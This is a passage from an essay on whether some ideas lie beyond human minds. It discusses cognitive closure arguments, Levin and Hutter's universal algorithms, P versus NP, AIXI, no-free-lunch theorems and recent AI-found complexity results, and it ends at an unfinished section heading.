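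Wolpert raises this difficulty and answers that people began to make tools for thinking, above all language, which helped them make better tools, and so on. But he suspects that this process has only enlarged the abilities people started with and has added no new ones. It would be hard for us to tell, because the step from dodging lions to general relativity looks huge to us but might look small to a mind that could see how much lay beyond it.

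### Finite strings of symbols

Wolpert's more original argument concerns the form of mathematics. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet ("1 + 1 = 2" has five), and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Human language has the same form. Some writers have thought people wonderfully lucky to have a language suited to the laws of nature. Wolpert's imaginary cynic asks whether an ant, which can formulate the rules of the universe only as scent trails, would think itself equally lucky. Language developed for things like boasting about a hunt, so it is more plausible that people notice only the parts of reality it fits than that it fits all of reality.

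Wolpert suggests that a different mathematics could include proofs that never end, and proofs whose steps are continuous, like the points on a line, so that no step has a "next" one. Logicians already study some infinitely long sentences, but they describe them in textbooks of finite length. Wolpert concludes that people can build finite structures that "point at" such a mathematics without ever having the mathematics itself in mind.

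The match between mathematics and language has a less worrying explanation, which is that discrete symbols survive copying. Someone who sees a smudged A can write a clean one, whereas each copy of a hand-drawn curve adds small errors to those of the last. So any creature that has to store its thoughts or pass them on has a reason to use symbols, whatever the thoughts are about. Genes are finite strings too, in a four-letter alphabet, and they are billions of years older than speech. Strings are also a much less restrictive medium than ants' scent trails, none of which describes a sentence. A string can describe a scent trail, or a photograph, as precisely as anyone likes.

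None of this proves that strings can capture everything. Nearly all real numbers, for instance, have no name in any given system of finite strings. But algorithms work on finite strings by definition. If part of reality can't be put into that form, it is closed to every mind that runs on algorithms, including AI, and only a machine more powerful than a Turing machine could have the ideas that people lack. Even if Wolpert's argument about form is correct, it gives little reason to think that an ordinary computer could have those ideas.

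### An argument in English about the limits of English

Wolpert's essay is itself a finite string of symbols. If such strings can't capture all of reality, the part they miss might include something that refutes the essay. Wolpert accepts this and compares his position with Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms that covers basic arithmetic is incomplete, because one can construct in it a true sentence that amounts to "this sentence cannot be proved in this system". He also showed that no such system can prove its own consistency. Mathematicians still trust their theorems. Similarly, quantum mechanics assigns a tiny probability to a lion appearing beside you on the sofa, but physicists don't take precautions against it. The mere possibility of a refutation that nobody can conceive of is no reason to reject an argument.

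This seems a good answer to the charge of incoherence. One can use a language to show that it is incomplete, and Gödel did something very like this. But if people may disregard an inconceivable refutation because it is merely possible, they may disregard inconceivable features of the world for the same reason. The essay therefore needs positive evidence that such features exist, and that evidence has to come from the biology and the form of mathematics.

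### Knowing a truth without being able to picture it

The most developed reply to McGinn is *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, by the philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry (2017). They distinguish two senses in which a truth might be beyond people. In representational closure, people could never produce the true theory of something. In psychological closure, they could never grasp the theory intuitively, even if they had it. A theory's being easy to grasp is separate from its being true. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Sun going round the Earth, is easy to picture but false. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in two places at once, which may be impossible to picture, but physicists use Schrödinger's equation to predict with great accuracy what particles do.

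Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn confuses being unable to find a theory with being unable to find it intuitive. He claims that people can never find the true theory of consciousness, and his evidence is that they find the problem bewildering. In a later book he writes that "the head spins" and that it is "numbingly difficult" to make sense of consciousness arising from matter. This would show at most that nobody will find the true theory intuitive. Much of science was counterintuitive when it was new, including the idea that the Earth moves.

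Chomsky sees the same history as a retreat. Isaac Newton thought it absurd that one body could pull on another across empty space, and believed no competent thinker could accept the idea. Later physicists stopped worrying about this. According to Chomsky, they had quietly given up on an intelligible world and settled for intelligible *theories* of it. So Vlerick and Boudry count gravity as a success and Chomsky counts it as a mystery, though they agree about what happened. They disagree about whether understanding something requires more than a true theory that works.

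Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, makes two further points. The first is that a mind can be closed to one way of representing a thing without being closed to the thing itself. For example, two creatures might locate a point in space differently, one by using coordinates on two axes and the other by zooming in through a grid of frames within frames. Perhaps neither could ever learn the other's method, but both can find the point. Alien scientists might similarly have theories that no person could read, about a world that people describe just as well in their own way. This is certainly possible, but Vlerick's example doesn't establish that there is always a human way to describe what the aliens describe.

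The second point is that scientists don't rely on their brains alone. McGinn once wrote that people walk naturally and swim with effort, and that they shouldn't even attempt to fly. Vlerick replies that people fly in aeroplanes. Writing, mathematics, telescopes and other people similarly extend thought, and they can change how people reason as well as how much they can process. Immanuel Kant argued that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as absolute. Einstein conceived of them differently with the help of mathematics that others had developed. In *The end of science?* (2020), Boudry, Vlerick and Taner Edis add that people can combine such aids without any obvious limit. Anyone who declares something a permanent mystery should therefore have to show that no possible combination would help.

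It is fair to demand this of McGinn, who claims to know where one of the limits lies. But nobody could meet the demand, because nobody can survey tools that haven't been invented yet. Failing to meet it is therefore little evidence of whether there are any limits. Vlerick grants that some of the world may be beyond us, and Vlerick and Boudry say in a footnote that they haven't shown otherwise. They have refuted the inference from "human minds have limits" to "some truths are closed to human minds", but the conclusion could still be true.

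Boudry also reports an objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, made in a public debate. A dog will never find out whether there is a largest prime, but it can't understand the question either, whereas people can ask how brains produce consciousness and improve the question by asking it. This counts against McGinn's comparison with animals, though his puzzled Humean mind is a reminder that a mind can sense a problem without having the concepts to solve it. The objection doesn't answer Wolpert, who is talking about questions nobody can ask. Boudry says only that we can never rule such questions out, that nothing can be said about them, and that it is arrogant to presume some will always stay unknown, but it seems no more modest to presume that none will.

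### Is writing an idea down the same as grasping it?

If thinking is running an algorithm, no idea is strictly inexpressible, because the program and memory of the mind that has the idea already describe it. The same is true of the "xeno-representations" that a language model might contain. But another mind may not be able to understand the description, just as a rat in a maze that can only be solved using prime numbers would not be helped by a definition of them on the wall.

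Grasping an idea presumably involves being able to do things with it, such as recognising new examples, working out consequences and noticing where it might be useful. Vlerick and Boudry similarly hold that understanding in the representational sense takes a coherent web of representations, not just a single true sentence. By this standard physicists grasp superposition very well. They design experiments around it and build devices that depend on it, and lack only the feeling that it makes sense.

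That makes quantum mechanics a rather easy case. Suppose instead that someone had a program made of a trillion numbers that predicted earthquakes perfectly, but nobody could summarise it. In a way, people would have a true theory of earthquakes, and they could benefit from running it. But they would have to run it again to find out what it implied about a new situation, and they would have no idea how to extend it to volcanoes. Vlerick discusses a colour-blind man who learns which objects are red by asking his wife, so he can sort them only while she is available.

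People in this condition would have the theory, so they would not be representationally closed in Vlerick and Boudry's sense. But they would lack much more than a feeling of understanding. If minds are algorithms, an idea closed to humans would probably be, in practice, a string that people can store, copy and execute but can't think with.

### From counting to complex numbers

People have got past limits they could not have described beforehand. Euclid, for example, defined a number as a collection of units, so no number in his sense gives 2 when multiplied by 3. One can fix this using only whole numbers, by treating the pair (2, 3) as a new number, two thirds, and counting two pairs (a, b) and (c, d) as equal whenever a × d = b × c. By this rule (2, 3) and (4, 6) are the same number, because 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 are both 12.

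Complex numbers took much longer. In 1545 the Italian mathematician Girolamo Cardano tried to divide 10 into two parts whose product is 40. The usual method gives 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15. These add up to 10, and their product is 25 + 15, which is 40. But the square of any ordinary number is zero or more, so √−15 did not seem to be a number. Cardano thought the result useless.

In 1572 Rafael Bombelli found a use for square roots of negative numbers. The equation x³ = 15x + 4 has the ordinary solution 4, since 64 = 60 + 4, but Cardano's formula for such equations gives the cube root of 2 + √−121 plus the cube root of 2 − √−121. Bombelli treated √−1 as if it were a number and applied the usual rules to it. He found that the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1. When he added them, the √−1 terms cancelled, leaving 4.

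So people could calculate with these numbers long before they knew what the numbers were. Around 1800 Caspar Wessel and Jean-Robert Argand independently pictured them as points on a plane, where multiplying by √−1 is a quarter turn. In the 1830s William Rowan Hamilton defined them as pairs of ordinary numbers, with the rule that (a, b) times (c, d) is (ac − bd, ad + bc). The pair (0, 1) serves as √−1, because its square is (−1, 0).

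A mathematician in 1500 would have said that negative numbers have no square roots, not that people lacked the concept of a complex number. People later got past this limit without setting out to. The notation let them keep following the rules beyond the point where they understood them, and they developed an intuition for complex numbers more than two hundred years later. In Wolpert's terms, Bombelli was only pointing at complex numbers, but in this case pointing was the first stage of grasping them.

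The example also bears on Chomsky's reply to Deutsch, who holds that people can go on finding better explanations forever. Chomsky says that infinite doesn't mean unlimited, since there are infinitely many integers and they don't include the reals. This is correct, but people who started with the integers did get to the reals, so a mind can lack an idea and still have everything it needs to build it. In 1872 Richard Dedekind defined each real number as a way of cutting all the fractions into a lower set and an upper set. For the square root of 2, the lower set contains the negative fractions and all those whose square is less than 2.

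Still, the history of numbers is a favourable example for optimists. Each new kind of number turned out to be made of pairs or sets of older ones, so people already had the concepts they needed. This would not be true of an idea that can't be built from human concepts. Histories of mathematics also naturally describe the limits that people got past, because nobody can write the history of a limit that no one has noticed.

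### Telling a closed idea from a difficult one

Long failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that the solution is closed to human minds, and McGinn himself calls it suggestive but "scarcely conclusive". People failed for thousands of years to explain heredity before they succeeded. Boudry points out that reaching the end of inquiry might feel more like getting stuck in a bog than hitting a wall, with each step harder than the last. Working on a very difficult idea that humans could eventually grasp would feel much the same.

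Experimenters can tell that prime numbers are closed to rats, and not just difficult for them, because the experimenters have the concept themselves. They can build a maze based on primes, try different kinds of training and see whether the rats ever do better than chance. Running the same experiment on people would require a mind that already has an idea people lack. Wolpert suggests asking such minds whether there are things we can't conceive of. They might be whales, extraterrestrials or our own successors, biological or artificial, which he expects within 50 to 100 years. But such a mind might wrongly conclude that we can't learn an idea when it has only taught the idea badly.

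A better test would be to have the other mind try to teach. Suppose a machine is consistently right about something people can check, and researchers have good evidence that it relies on one particular idea. The machine teaches people the idea by any method, with whatever tools they want, and they then face new cases without its help. If the idea is merely difficult, some of them should slowly improve and begin to get cases right that are unlike any they were taught. If they all stay at the level of chance for years, while the same methods succeed with human ideas that take just as long to write down, the better explanation is that the idea is closed to human minds. Without that comparison, they might be failing only because the idea is long. Researchers have made a small start on this kind of experiment in chess, where they have tried to teach grandmasters concepts taken from the program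 AlphaZero.

If even one person learned the idea, it would not be closed to human minds, but if everyone failed, the question would stay open because some untried tool might still help people learn it. If no available mind has the idea, nobody can teach it, so people couldn't tell whether it is closed to them or they just haven't thought of it yet.

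## Whether a best algorithm exists and is already known

Mathematicians can prove theorems about all algorithms at once, including undiscovered ones. Some of these theorems seem to support the mapped view, because they describe one known program that keeps pace with every other, or define the best possible agent. Others show that certain problems have no best program. Nearly all of them concern enormous inputs or idealised machines, so their relevance here depends on how much they imply about minds of realistic size.

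### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method for any problem whose answers are easy to check. Suppose someone wants the two prime factors of a large number. Finding them may be hard, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Levin's method uses no knowledge of factoring:

1. List all possible programs.
2. Run them all in parallel, and give each program of L bits a share of about 2^−L of the computing time. A 10-bit program gets a thousandth, and a 20-bit program gets a millionth.
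3. Whenever a program prints something, check whether it is a correct answer.
4. Stop at the first answer that passes.

If the fastest program for the problem has L bits and takes T steps, including checking the answer, Levin's search gives it one step in every 2^L and so ends after at most 2^L × T steps. The factor 2^L stays the same however large the input is. If the best factoring program takes n³ steps for a number of n digits, Levin's search takes a constant times n³, even if nobody has discovered that program.

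A short program known for over fifty years is as fast as any method anyone will ever find, up to a constant factor. This doesn't settle the dispute in favor of the mapped view, because the constant factor can be enormous. For a program of 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters of text, it is 2^1000, or about 10^301. A computer that had performed a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36.

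The factor is the time it takes to find a program by going through all the others. It counts as a constant because it doesn't depend on the input, but it includes all the time needed for discovery, which is where the two views differ. One could save the winning program and reuse it, so that the search would run only once, but even one search would take too long.

Hutter notes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) that people have nevertheless applied Levin search successfully, "when handled with care". It can work if the programming language makes the right programs short. In a language where the solution takes 20 bits, the factor is only about a million. But choosing such a language usually takes some knowledge of what the solution looks like.

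### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin's search also fails when there is no quick way to check an answer. If a program's answer is that a puzzle has no solution, for example, there may be no simple way to check it. Hutter's algorithm replaces the check with a mathematical proof. The user supplies any correct program for the problem, however slow, and the algorithm then runs three processes side by side.

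- One process, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs in a formal logic. It picks out those which prove that some program always gives the same results as the original and never exceeds some time limit.
- Another, also with 10%, calculates these time limits for the input at hand and keeps track of which program promises to finish soonest.
- The third, with 80%, runs the current favourite for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and switches whenever a better one turns up.

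Hutter proves that for every program p with such a proof, the total time on an input x is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

where t(x) is the proven time limit of p, and d and c are numbers that depend on p but not on x. Usually t(x) is easy to calculate, so for large inputs the algorithm is only about five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct.

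Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method takes about 2n³ steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes about n^2.81. Hutter wondered whether a method with n² log n steps might exist, in which case the universal algorithm would automatically match it. OpenAI has since settled the question. In October 2026 its model found methods that take n^(2.25+ε) steps for any ε above zero, according to *Open No More* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. In November the company proved that no method built from ordinary arithmetic can have an exponent below 2.25. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2.

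In a sense, then, Hutter's algorithm could already multiply matrices this fast in 2002, when no one knew how. Nobody could have noticed, because the constant c is about 40 × 2^(l+1) times the square of l, where l is the length of the required proof in bits. A one-page proof might have 20,000 bits, and 2^20,000 is about 10^6,020. Hutter calls these constants "tremendous" and points out that the usual notation for growth rates, which ignores constant factors, treats 10^42 as equivalent to 1.

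Hutter also shows that, because the universal algorithm is short, the fastest program for a problem is always among the shortest programs that provably solve it, up to constants of this kind. Longer and more sophisticated programs can save only a finite number of steps. But that number could be 10^6,020, so although the result looks very helpful to the mapped view, it isn't a good reason to expect no great surprises from bigger minds.

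### Problems with no best algorithm

Hutter has a good reason to consider only programs that come with a proof. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, even ignoring constant factors. For any program that solves such a problem, another is exponentially faster on all but finitely many inputs, a third is exponentially faster than the second, and so on without end.

The proof constructs such a yes-or-no problem from a numbered list of all programs and a function r that grows so fast that each value is more than 2 to the power of the one before. If program i keeps answering inputs of size x in fewer than r(x − i) steps, then the correct answer on one of those inputs is defined to be the opposite of the program's answer. Any program i that solves the problem therefore needs at least r(x − i) steps on nearly every input.

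Computing the correct answers requires running the other programs to see which to contradict. The low-numbered programs take the longest to run, because they have the largest allowances. But the definition contradicts each program only once, so the contradictions of the first thousand programs form a finite list. A program with that list built in can skip those thousand and needs only about r(x − 1,001) steps. Extending the list to cover the first 1,001 programs makes it exponentially faster again.

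Blum's theorem proves that people will never have the best algorithm for every problem. But it gives the unexplored-space view little support. Every improvement is just a longer list of exceptions, with no new idea, and no algorithm can generate the lists. The problem used in the proof was also designed for that purpose and is of no other interest.

Matrix multiplication is a milder and more natural case. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved in 1982 that for any single method of the standard type, there is a slightly faster one, so the exponents in the running times approach their limit without reaching it. But an improvement as small as lowering the exponent from 2.2501 to 2.25001 would hardly be a new way of thinking.

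### P versus NP

Blind search adds an exponential overhead to both Levin's and Hutter's methods. For a huge class of problems, whether some cleverer general method could avoid that overhead is the question of P versus NP. The question belongs to computational complexity, the study of how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which some algorithm can *check* a proposed solution that quickly.

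Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying all the groups. The general version of this problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Tens of thousands of problems are known to be equivalent in this way, including finding the shortest tour of a set of cities.

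If P equals NP, and an algorithm for NP problems is fast enough to use, then finding a solution is never much harder than checking one. Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that one could then efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. A computer can also quickly check whether a short, fast program reproduces a body of data, so a mind with this algorithm could find the simplest such program and perhaps learn the law behind the data.

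A mind with a practical, fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would be about as close as an ordinary computer could come to a further great step in the history of minds. It could compute nothing that existing computers can't compute in principle, but finding a good answer would take it little more effort than recognising one. It would still need a quick test for a good answer, which nobody has for novels or political constitutions. Some precisely defined tasks would also stay hard, such as perfect play in chess on ever larger boards, which takes exponential time whether or not P equals NP.

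If P = NP, Levin's search already finds a solution to any NP problem that has one in polynomial time (a time bounded by a fixed power of the input size), but its constant factor is too large for practical use. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives a version of the search whose stated running time is that of the best program multiplied by only the square of the length of a proof. Without a hidden exponential factor, that would imply P = NP. If a puzzle has a solution, the solution itself gives a short proof that the program which just prints "yes" is correct. With the stated running time, the search would find this program quickly, so if it found nothing in the time allowed, the answer would be no. The exponential factor is therefore probably still in the constants.

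As of early December 2026, P versus NP is unsolved. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P does not equal NP. Fortnow agrees and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of every neural network. One reader replied that proving the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and that mathematicians eventually did so.

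Aaronson wrote on 25 November that for the first time a proof felt "not far". He had just seen AI systems prove several limits on all algorithms of a given type, which complexity theorists had hardly ever managed to do. One was the limit on matrix multiplication. Another concerned the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large matrices both are sums of a huge number of products, but in the determinant half of the products have a minus sign. The minus signs allow a shortcut, essentially the elimination method that solves the puzzle of the 100 lamps. No one had found a shortcut for the permanent.

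On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that no fast algorithm exists, at least among methods that only add and multiply. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof shows the number of operations must grow faster than any fixed power of n. Leslie Valiant posed the problem in the late 1970s as an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. Fortnow sees no technique in the proof that would establish a similar limit for ordinary programs, which can do more than add and multiply.

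These theorems show that some kinds of undiscovered method do not exist. If P ≠ NP, then no mind of any kind has a general shortcut for NP-complete problems, which seems to support the view that the possible forms of problem solving are already known. But the theorem would concern only the hardest cases as problems grow without limit. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP is compatible with programs that do well on all the problems people care about. The theorem would also not exclude a mind with far better methods than people have for typical cases.

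### A limit that turned out not to exist

Many complexity theorists also believe a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true together, where each condition has a form like "A or B or not C". With n variables there are 2^n combinations of true and false to try. The hypothesis states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so a better algorithm could shrink the exponent only by a constant factor.

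In October 2026 a model built by OpenAI found an algorithm that does better. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as roughly 2 to the power of n × log log n / √(log n), and for large enough n that exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n. A day after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which one of its Claude models had discovered. Researchers had derived limits on many other problems by assuming the hypothesis, which these results show is false.

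Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility whenever the problem has fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so the algorithm offers no speedup in practice. The case is good evidence that experts can be wrong about the limits of algorithms, but it gives no evidence that any mind could exploit the mistake. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the result about the permanent.

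### The best possible agent

One can also try to define the best possible mind rather than the best algorithm for each problem, as Marcus Hutter did in 2000 with an agent called AIXI. The definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low complexity, because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

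AIXI receives observations and rewards from its surroundings and starts with no information about how they work. It gives every program that might be generating its observations a starting weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. It discards the programs that its observations have contradicted. Then it calculates the weighted average future reward of each available action across the remaining programs, and takes the action with the highest average.

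Shane Legg and Hutter turned this idea into a scale of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about 10^27 times as much as one that takes 100. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction.

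If this is the right scale, Hutter has already defined the most intelligent possible agent, AIXI, and every future mind would score below it. But no one can build AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexities in general, and AIXI would have to run every program to the end, including those that never end. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that even the score can be computed only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Hutter also defined a version of AIXI that does at least as well as any agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per decision. This version needs about t × 2^l steps per decision, where 2^l is Levin's factor again.

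A deeper difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. For a system that only predicts, the choice of language matters little in the long run. A program of fixed length can translate one language into another, so a predictor with a strange language makes only a limited number of extra mistakes before the data correct it. An agent's actions, however, determine which data it gets.

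Jan Leike and Hutter exploited this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). In some languages, a very short program describes a world where any departure from one particular habit, such as sitting still, leads to zero reward forever. AIXI would give this world a large weight, so it would sit still and never find out that the actual world was different. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this a dogmatic prior and shows that it can make AIXI stick to any computable habit as long as the expected rewards don't fall too close to zero. Another choice of language makes all actions look equally good to an AIXI that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead.

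Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg-Hutter score is entirely subjective, because almost any behaviour can score close to the top of the scale with a suitable language, and an AIXI built on one language can do terribly when measured by another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain that any overall score of intelligence needs an arbitrary weighting, and for this score that has been proved. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection to the weighting, that there is no good reason to build a preference for simple hypotheses into a definition of intelligence.

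An agent can explore by occasionally picking one of the hypotheses it still considers possible and acting for a while as if it were true, a method called Thompson sampling. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), this can mitigate AIXI's failure to learn the best behaviour. But exploring can also be dangerous, since an agent that tests whether every mushroom is edible may die of poisoning. AIXI remains a useful picture of what ideal learning might be like, but it doesn't provide a fixed standard for measuring people's progress.

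### Why good predictors are long

No one can run AIXI, and no short, elegant program can take its place by predicting nearly everything simple enough to be predictable. Legg proved this in 2006 in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* The proof again uses the sequence that reverses a predictor's own predictions, which that predictor always gets wrong. This sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because the reversal adds only a few bits. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must itself contain about a million bits.

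Beyond a certain complexity n, nobody can prove that a particular program learns to predict every sequence up to complexity n. Such a proof would also show that the program's own complexity is at least about n. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that no consistent system of axioms can prove a lower bound like this once n is much larger than the complexity of the system itself. Otherwise, a short program could search through the system's proofs for the first one showing that some string has a complexity above, say, a billion, and print that string. This is a contradiction, because no short program can print a string that complex.

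Powerful predictors are long, there are a great many of them, and we can't prove mathematically which ones are powerful. This seems to count against the hope that the theory of intelligence is nearly complete, but a program can be long because it contains many methods or because it contains many facts. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, most of which come from its training data, while the program that trains it is fairly short. The mapped view is compatible with future minds knowing vastly more than people do. Length is a problem for that view only if much of it consists of methods, and Legg's theorem doesn't distinguish methods from facts.

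### No free lunch in a world without patterns

David Wolpert suspects that people lack mental tools they can't imagine. He is better known for the "no free lunch" theorems, some of which he proved with William Macready. According to these theorems, when all possible problems are given equal weight, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases outside their training data, and so do all search methods that never try the same solution twice.

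To see why, suppose each of ten boxes contains a 0 or a 1, and all 1,024 ways of filling them are equally likely. Someone opens nine boxes and finds a 1 in each. The tenth is still equally likely to contain a 0 or a 1, so the contents of the first nine give no information about it. Someone who predicts another 1 will do no better, on average, than someone who predicts a 0.

The theorems give equal weight to every possible way of filling the boxes, and when there are many boxes, nearly all of the ways have no pattern. If our world were like that, there would be nothing to learn, and no mind would be smarter than another, only suited to different problems. But our world has regularities, such as the sun rising every day, and methods that assume simple patterns will continue do far better than methods that assume they will break. One mind can therefore be better than another at every problem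 that comes up, and worse only at problems that never do. The theorems still show that a learner's success depends on how well its expectations match its surroundings. Another learner could beat people wherever the world has regularities that human expectations don't suit, but the theorems don't establish whether there are such places.

### Chollet's ball

The AI researcher François Chollet has used a different notion of intelligence to argue that people are already near its upper limit. In a social media post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He says raising it is more like "making the ball rounder" than building the taller tower people imagine. Once a ball is very round, further work hardly makes a difference. Machines will have advantages in speed, working memory and recall, but Chollet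 thinks people can mostly get these from external tools.

The ratio comes from Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some averaging over tasks, the definition is roughly

intelligence = difficulty of generalisation ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

If two people drive equally well but one needed ten lessons and the other a hundred, the first is more intelligent by this measure. A chess program that has played millions of games against itself may be far more skilled than a grandmaster and still score lower, because it needed much more practice. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, a set of puzzles Chollet designed to measure this ability, test-takers must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

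Such a ratio plausibly has a bound. After 2, 4 and 8, the next number might be 16, if each number is double the one before, or 14, if the gaps grow by 2 each time. No learner, however clever, can tell which from those three numbers alone. Evidence contains a limited amount of information, and a perfect learner would extract all of it.

The further claim that people are already close to the bound needs evidence. Towell cites human scores of about 85% on ARC, at a time when AI systems with far more data did much worse. But outperforming those systems doesn't show that people are close to the bound.

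Towell, a blogger and novelist, agrees with Chollet that a figure like "10,000 IQ" is meaningless and that people learn efficiently from few examples, but argues that this efficiency is limited to the kinds of problems that evolution tested. People can consciously hold about seven things in mind at once, so they have to simplify. This works well for the social life of a small group or the steps in making a tool but badly, in Towell's view, when hundreds of variables depend on one another at once. Someone can record 500 variables in a notebook but still has to think about them seven at a time, and so can't see a pattern that appears only in all 500 together. Towell's example is protein folding, which people studied for decades before the program AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins.

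Towell also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem does guarantee that the ball is flat somewhere, but the flat places might all be among the patternless problems that nobody will ever meet. Towell's argument about working memory is more interesting, but too strong as stated. Suppose a pattern depends on whether the number of 1s among 500 digits is odd or even. Seeing any seven of the digits, or even any 499, gives no hint of the answer, yet a child can find it by going through the list and keeping a tally. Similarly, a person can solve a hundred equations in a hundred unknowns by elimination, handling only a few numbers at a time. Someone with a narrow working memory can therefore use a pattern that involves many variables if they know the method, though they may well struggle to notice the pattern or make sense of it.

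People also built AlphaFold, so Chollet could count it among the external tools. Towell would answer that its users get the protein shapes but can't follow the reasoning behind them. They would again be disagreeing about whether having a theory that works is the same as understanding it, and Chollet's comparison of intelligence to the roundness of a ball doesn't settle that.

A more basic problem with using Chollet's bound to defend the mapped view is that the ratio counts prior knowledge and experience, but not computing time. In the lamp puzzle, anyone who knows the wiring already has all the information there is. A mind that uses trial and error and a mind that uses elimination therefore have the same ratio, though only the second finishes in a reasonable time. So even if human learning were perfectly efficient in Chollet's sense, people could still be missing methods that matter enormously.

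### Sight and touch

For a few simple tasks, researchers can calculate the bound and measure how close people come to it. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of a raised bar by sight, touch, or both. The equipment simulated the bar, so they could blur its image or make its height look slightly different from how it felt.

When two measurements have independent, bell-shaped errors, the best way to combine them is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its typical error. For example, if sight has a typical error of 3 millimetres and touch one of 4, the weights are in the ratio 1/9 to 1/16, so sight should count for 64% and touch for 36%. The combined estimate then has a typical error of 2.4 millimetres, less than either sense alone.

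Ernst and Banks first measured how reliable each sense was on its own, and used this to predict how people would judge the bar using both. The predictions fitted closely. When the image was clear, people relied mostly on their eyes, and as it got noisier they shifted towards touch by about the right amount. Their combined judgements were also about as precise as the formula allows, so a superintelligence with the same eyes and fingers could hardly do better than an ordinary adult on this task.

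But the bound takes the errors of the eyes and fingers as given, and better sensors would beat it. The task also has only two sources of information and one quantity to estimate, and people get feedback on it every time they pick something up. Even so, later experiments by Monica Gori and colleagues found that children under about eight don't combine the two senses this way, so adults seem to owe their near-perfect performance partly to years of practice. It would be risky to infer much from this about unfamiliar problems, where nobody has practised and the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis. People make large, systematic errors in many simple probability problems, and the best programs now beat them easily at chess and Go. For a task like finding a new law of physics, no one can calculate what a perfect learner would have done with the same evidence, so no one knows how much better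 it would have done than a human physicist.

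## How much of algorithm design people have explored

Computer scientists have been designing algorithms in earnest since the 1940s. If they had found nearly all the good ones, new discoveries should by now be rare and mostly small, and there should be many proofs that existing methods can't be beaten. Surveys of the textbooks show roughly this pattern. But a few discoveries in the same period surprised almost everyone, and the two views differ over whether these were new kinds of algorithm or only new combinations of familiar parts.

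### A survey of 113 problems

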